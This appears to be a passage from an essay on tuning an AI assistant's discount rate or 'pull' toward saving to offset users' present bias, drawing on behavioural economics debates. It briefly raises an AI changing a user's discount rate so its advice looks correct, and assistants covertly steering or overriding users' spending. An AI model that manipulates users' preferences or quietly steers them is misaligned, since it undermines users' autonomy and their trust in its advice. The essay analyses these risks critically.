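Cannell suggests tuning the AI's discount rate to the user's, though he warns that too much tuning would make maximizing her power diverge from serving her values. A more basic problem is that a user with present bias has no single rate to match. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, she values next year at 0.665 of this year, but each year after that at 0.95 of the year before it.

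An assistant that adopts 0.665 copies her bias and will favour the holiday as strongly as she does. Adopting 0.95 removes both the pull and the offset. In the two-period model, k falls to 1, and she spends 60 percent of her wealth in the first period when 51 percent would be best. If the assistant instead ignored what she asked for on payday and planned her spending at 0.95 alone, she would spend the right amount, but only because the assistant was overriding her present bias directly.

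Matching may also fail to remove the pull. If the assistant adds a separate bonus for open options, its discount rate determines how quickly the bonus fades, but someone still has to choose how much weight the bonus gets.

A commenter on Cannell's post raised a related problem with dividing the future into a short term and a long term. Any fixed cutoff creates odd results on either side of it, so the cutoff might have to move with the situation. The same commenter tentatively suggested an assistant that normally preserves options but switches to helping with a particular goal when it detects that the person means to commit to that goal. That would let the hovering lander land. With money, however, the assistant would switch off the pull on payday, just when her present bias is distorting her choice. It could instead follow the intention she expressed a month earlier, but then it would have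 to choose between her two intentions.

Cannell also expects people to become more patient as they get better at foreseeing and steering the future, because he thinks discounting comes from uncertainty about plans. He concedes that an AI may have an incentive to change a user's discount rate to match its own. The long-run standard takes the user's δ as given, so changing it would not correct a mistake. An assistant that persuaded her to move from δ = 0.95 to δ = 0.999 would change which choice counts as right, and its old advice would then look correct.

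### Estimating each user's bias

A designer could instead have the assistant estimate each user's β and set k = 1/β for that user. Even rough estimates would help. Suppose the random error in an estimate is as large as the real differences between users, as Meier and Sprenger's correlation of 0.5 between repeated tests roughly implies. If the assistant sets its pull halfway between the value implied by the estimate and the value that suits the average user, the average loss in the mixed population falls from $119 to about $60. With four independent estimates per user, the loss falls to about $24.

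Averaging doesn't remove an error that every estimate shares, though, such as confusing present bias with ordinary impatience. In the two-period model, a user's spending depends only on the product βδ. A user with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 and a user with β = 1 and δ = 0.7 both spend 58.8 percent of their wealth in the first period. The first user should spend 50 percent, but 58.8 percent is best for the second.

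Observing users' spending for longer may not help an assistant identify present bias. Suppose both users have logarithmic enjoyment and no fixed end to their lives. A user with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 then spends 7 percent of her wealth every year, as does a user with no present bias and δ = 0.93. An assistant could study their accounts for decades without telling them apart. If it mistook the unbiased user for the biased one and applied a pull of 1.43, she would spend 5 percent a year instead of the 7 percent that suits her.

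The two users do differ in what they plan. The biased user plans to spend 5 percent next year and then spends 7, while the other plans to spend 7 and does. An assistant that hears about plans as well as purchases therefore has evidence that isn't in a bank statement. But a user may break a plan for an innocent reason, such as a new need. Rizzo and Whitman (2021) also point out in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* that someone who eats dessert only at weekends may seem to be breaking her diet when she is following it. Similarly, a holiday paid for with a bonus may be the one indulgence that a user's budget allows.

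Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed how a program might use such evidence in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They simulated people walking through a neighbourhood to find something to eat. One person sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A program that assumes people are consistent will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Theirs looks for the combination of preferences, mistaken beliefs and present bias that best explains her whole route. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer doughnut shop, so the route suggests that she gave in to temptation. Someone who foresees the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the shop, which is also informative. But the program can find the right explanation only if its designers included it among the possibilities.

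Two later projects build assistants for people with such biases. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), Sebastiaan De Peuter and Samuel Kaski describe an assistant that gives advice but leaves the decision to the user. When the user rejects good advice, the assistant uses the refusal to infer her biases and adapts its next suggestions. In simulations, this gave better results than assistants that acted in the user's place. If a user rejects savings advice only on payday, a similar assistant might learn to raise the subject a month earlier.

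Eura Nofshin and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, come closer to correcting the bias itself. They study tasks that require sustained effort before they bring much reward. Their AI models the person as a planner and can intervene on the parameters of her planning, including a discount factor that is too low for her to reach her goal. Such an intervention would aim to make the later reward count for more to her, whereas the pull makes it count for more in the assistant's calculation. Their evidence comes from theory and simulated people. Their approach also takes the goal as given and treats a low discount factor as a fault because it keeps her from reaching that goal. That is reasonable if she has asked for help with the goal, but how much to save itself depends on how patient she is.

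### Letting the user choose

An assistant doesn't need to estimate β if it offers users a commitment device and lets them decide. Another of Cannell's commenters proposed something similar, an AI that would never act without permission and would make offers like Clippy, the paperclip that used to pop up in Microsoft Office to suggest help. With the bonus, the assistant could ask a month before payday whether she wants to lock the money away.

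Users without present bias can decline a lock and lose nothing. If 28 percent of the biased users in the mixed population accept a lock that fully corrects their spending, the same take-up as in the Philippine trial, and everyone else declines, the average loss falls from $235 to about $170. A common pull of 1.2 reduces the average loss further, to $119, but it imposes losses on unbiased users. The lock produces a lower average loss than the pull once about half of the biased users accept it.

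Naive users are the main difficulty, since they don't expect to need a lock. But a naive user who is sure she will save anyway should see little harm in one, so a small reward might persuade her. An assistant with a strong pull toward open options would advise against the lock, as shown earlier. A designer who wants to offer commitment devices therefore has a reason to weaken the pull first.

### What nobody may be able to know

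Tuning the pull brings back Rizzo and Whitman's objection that policymakers lack the knowledge to correct other people's biases. In their 2009 article, they argue against deliberate offsets, such as officials using frightening stories to counter people's optimism about a risky product. To make the stories frightening enough but not too frightening, officials would have to know what a rational person would buy. But if they knew that, policy "could simply command the correct outcome" without the stories.

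This dilemma is less severe for present bias. In the two-period model, k = 1/β produces the right saving in both ordinary and urgent years, so a designer who knows β doesn't need to know how much the user should save in each. But Rizzo and Whitman also deny that a person has a single β. They think real discounting is closer to a smooth hyperbola, so the size of the bias depends on how far away the two dates being compared are. A tax on fatty food would then have to be higher at a convenience store than at a supermarket, and might have to become a subsidy for a wedding feast a year away.

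The same problem would affect a constant pull. Suppose a user gives an event t months away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t), and the right discount factor is 0.99 a month. When she compares this month with the next, the later month needs 9 percent more weight than she gives it. When she compares the twelfth month with the thirteenth, the later month needs only 3.5 percent more. When both months are more than about seven and a half years away, she already gives the later one too much weight. So a constant pull that suits her decisions about this weekend would distort her plans for retirement.

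Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, is more optimistic. He argues that people's errors are real and sometimes lead to terrible suffering, so we should compare the harm they do with the harm from errors that a correction would introduce. To find out what people want, he would look at what they choose when they are well informed, paying attention to everything that matters, free of biases such as present bias, unswayed by irrelevant changes in presentation, and choosing actively instead of accepting a default. He accepts that the best policy will sometimes be to do nothing.

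Rizzo and Whitman replied two months later that these questions assume away the problem. Well-informed people may choose differently from others because they are richer, not because they are informed, and people who are free of one bias may still have several more. Sunstein's main example is that car buyers may neglect what better fuel economy would save them on petrol. Rizzo and Whitman cite an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel explained those savings clearly to consumers and found no significant effect on what they bought. The buyers may have cared more about legroom and acceleration, or other biases may have kept them from acting on the information.

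An assistant can answer Sunstein's questions more easily than a government can, because it can put them all to the same person. It can ask her about the bonus a month ahead and again on payday, or before and after showing her what she owes on her credit card. Differences in income between groups then can't explain the results. But the objection about other biases still applies, because a month ahead she may be free of present bias and still be too optimistic about how happy she will be to stay at home.

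An assistant that keeps adjusting its pull may also change what it is measuring. Rizzo and Whitman describe a study in which researchers offered students a useful test of their mental abilities at either 9 p.m. or 1 a.m. Unpaid students prepared themselves for the inconvenient hour by rating the test as more important. Those offered $20 did not, which suggests the money replaced some of their own effort. Rizzo and Whitman worry that a government would respond to weaker self-control with stronger measures, until those measures replaced self-control entirely.

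An assistant that re-estimated β every month could repeat this cycle quickly. Suppose a user with β = 0.7 corrects half of her bias herself, raising her effective β to about 0.84. The assistant sets k at 1.2, and she relaxes a little because her savings look healthy. The assistant then measures a lower β and raises k, and so on until k reaches 1.43 and she makes no effort at all. She still saves the right amount, so the assistant's records would show nothing wrong, even though she now depends on it completely.

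Rizzo and Whitman's point about interacting biases counts against both removing the pull and relying on it. They cite Besharov's result that correcting one bias can make matters worse when another remains, so an engineer who removes the pull could do harm. But they also complain that advocates of intervention ignore such interactions except when it suits them. Their example is graphic cigarette warnings, which exaggerate the danger to make up for smokers' weak willpower. Smokers may already overestimate the general danger while believing that they will escape it, so a designer of warnings has to balance three biases instead of two. Saving may be just as complicated. Rizzo and Whitman note that impatient people can still save too much if they assume that their tastes won't change with age or avoid thinking about death. An assistant's pull toward accumulation would then make them save even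 more.

Which warning matters more depends on how long she has used the assistant. The pull may disrupt a new user's own habits and budgets, but after five years she may rely on it. So the knowledge problem is a reason both to withhold the pull from new users and to tell long-time users before removing it.

### Acting without the numbers

Under Yew-Kwang Ng's theory of the third best, policymakers who lack the relevant knowledge should follow the ideal rule, those with some knowledge should depart from it only as far as that knowledge supports, and those who know a great deal should calculate the second-best policy. For an assistant, the ideal rule is k = 1, which adds no pull. If its designers can't tell whether its users lean toward the present or the future on average, Ng's advice is to add none. If they have some evidence of an average bias toward the present, a small pull may be justified.

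The loss formula adds something about a pull that already exists but that nobody has measured. Write a for ln k and b for −ln β, as before, and suppose that the two are unrelated across users. For small biases, keeping the pull is better on average than removing it only if

mean of a² < 2 × (mean of a) × (mean of b)

The left side grows with uncertainty about the pull, while the right side depends only on the averages. Designers therefore don't need to know how much β varies to make this choice, but uncertainty about their own assistant weakens the case for keeping the pull. In the mixed population, a pull known to be 1.2 roughly halves the loss. If k is instead equally likely to be 1 or 1.43, depending on how the assistant counts goods, the average a is almost the same but the expected benefit is zero.

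Lipsey's objection, that ignorance favours no particular policy, still partly applies here. The formula assumes that b covers every error in how the user saves. If she also misjudges her lifespan or her future needs, b has to include those errors, and nobody knows the average of the total. But his objection doesn't support keeping the pull either. At most, it means the designers need to find out more, and they can measure k more easily than b, for instance by testing copies of the assistant on thousands of invented users whose β they already know.

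A pull that is obviously too strong may do less harm than the formula predicts. Rizzo and Whitman cite research finding that workers were more likely to opt out of a default pension savings rate when it was far from what suited them. Similarly, a user may quickly overrule an assistant that opposes every restaurant meal, but never notice one that makes each purchase seem slightly less worthwhile.

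### Whether anyone would add the pull

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for unjustified attachment to existing arrangements. When people think it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction, we should ask them about changing it in the other. If they object to both, they should explain why the present value is about the best. If they can't, they may be favouring it only because it already exists.

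A developer whose assistant has k = 1.2 might object both to removing the pull and to raising it to 1.4, because 1.2 is almost ideal for the mixed population. That would justify keeping 1.2 if she had measured her users and found such a mixture, but otherwise she is relying on a coincidence.

The test is harder to pass if we imagine an assistant without the pull. Presumably few designers would program it to overrate savings by 20 percent for every user without telling anyone. Pushing people to save isn't always wrong. Employers do it when they enrol workers in pensions, but they choose the rate, limit the push to retirement saving, tell workers about it and let them leave. Designers who wanted to help users save would probably add something similar, or offer a lock, before they considered a hidden error.

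Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to leave things as they are. One is the disruption caused by change, which applies to users who have come to rely on the pull. But this supports removing the pull gradually and with notice, not keeping it permanently. Another reason is that evolution may already have adapted a human trait to its environment, but this doesn't apply to the pull.

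They also describe a double reversal test, which is more favorable to the second-best argument. Suppose that more tempting advertising lowers a user's β from 0.8 to 0.7, and her assistant adds a pull of 1.14 to restore her earlier spending. Later the advertising stops and her β returns to 0.8. Should the assistant now drop the pull? With $30,000 to divide between two periods, she loses the equivalent of $30 if it stays and $186 if it goes. Someone who would keep it therefore has reason to think that she should have had a pull of this size before the advertising began. Someone who would drop it must think that her β of 0.8 was part of how she wanted to live rather than a mistake, so there was no bias to offset.
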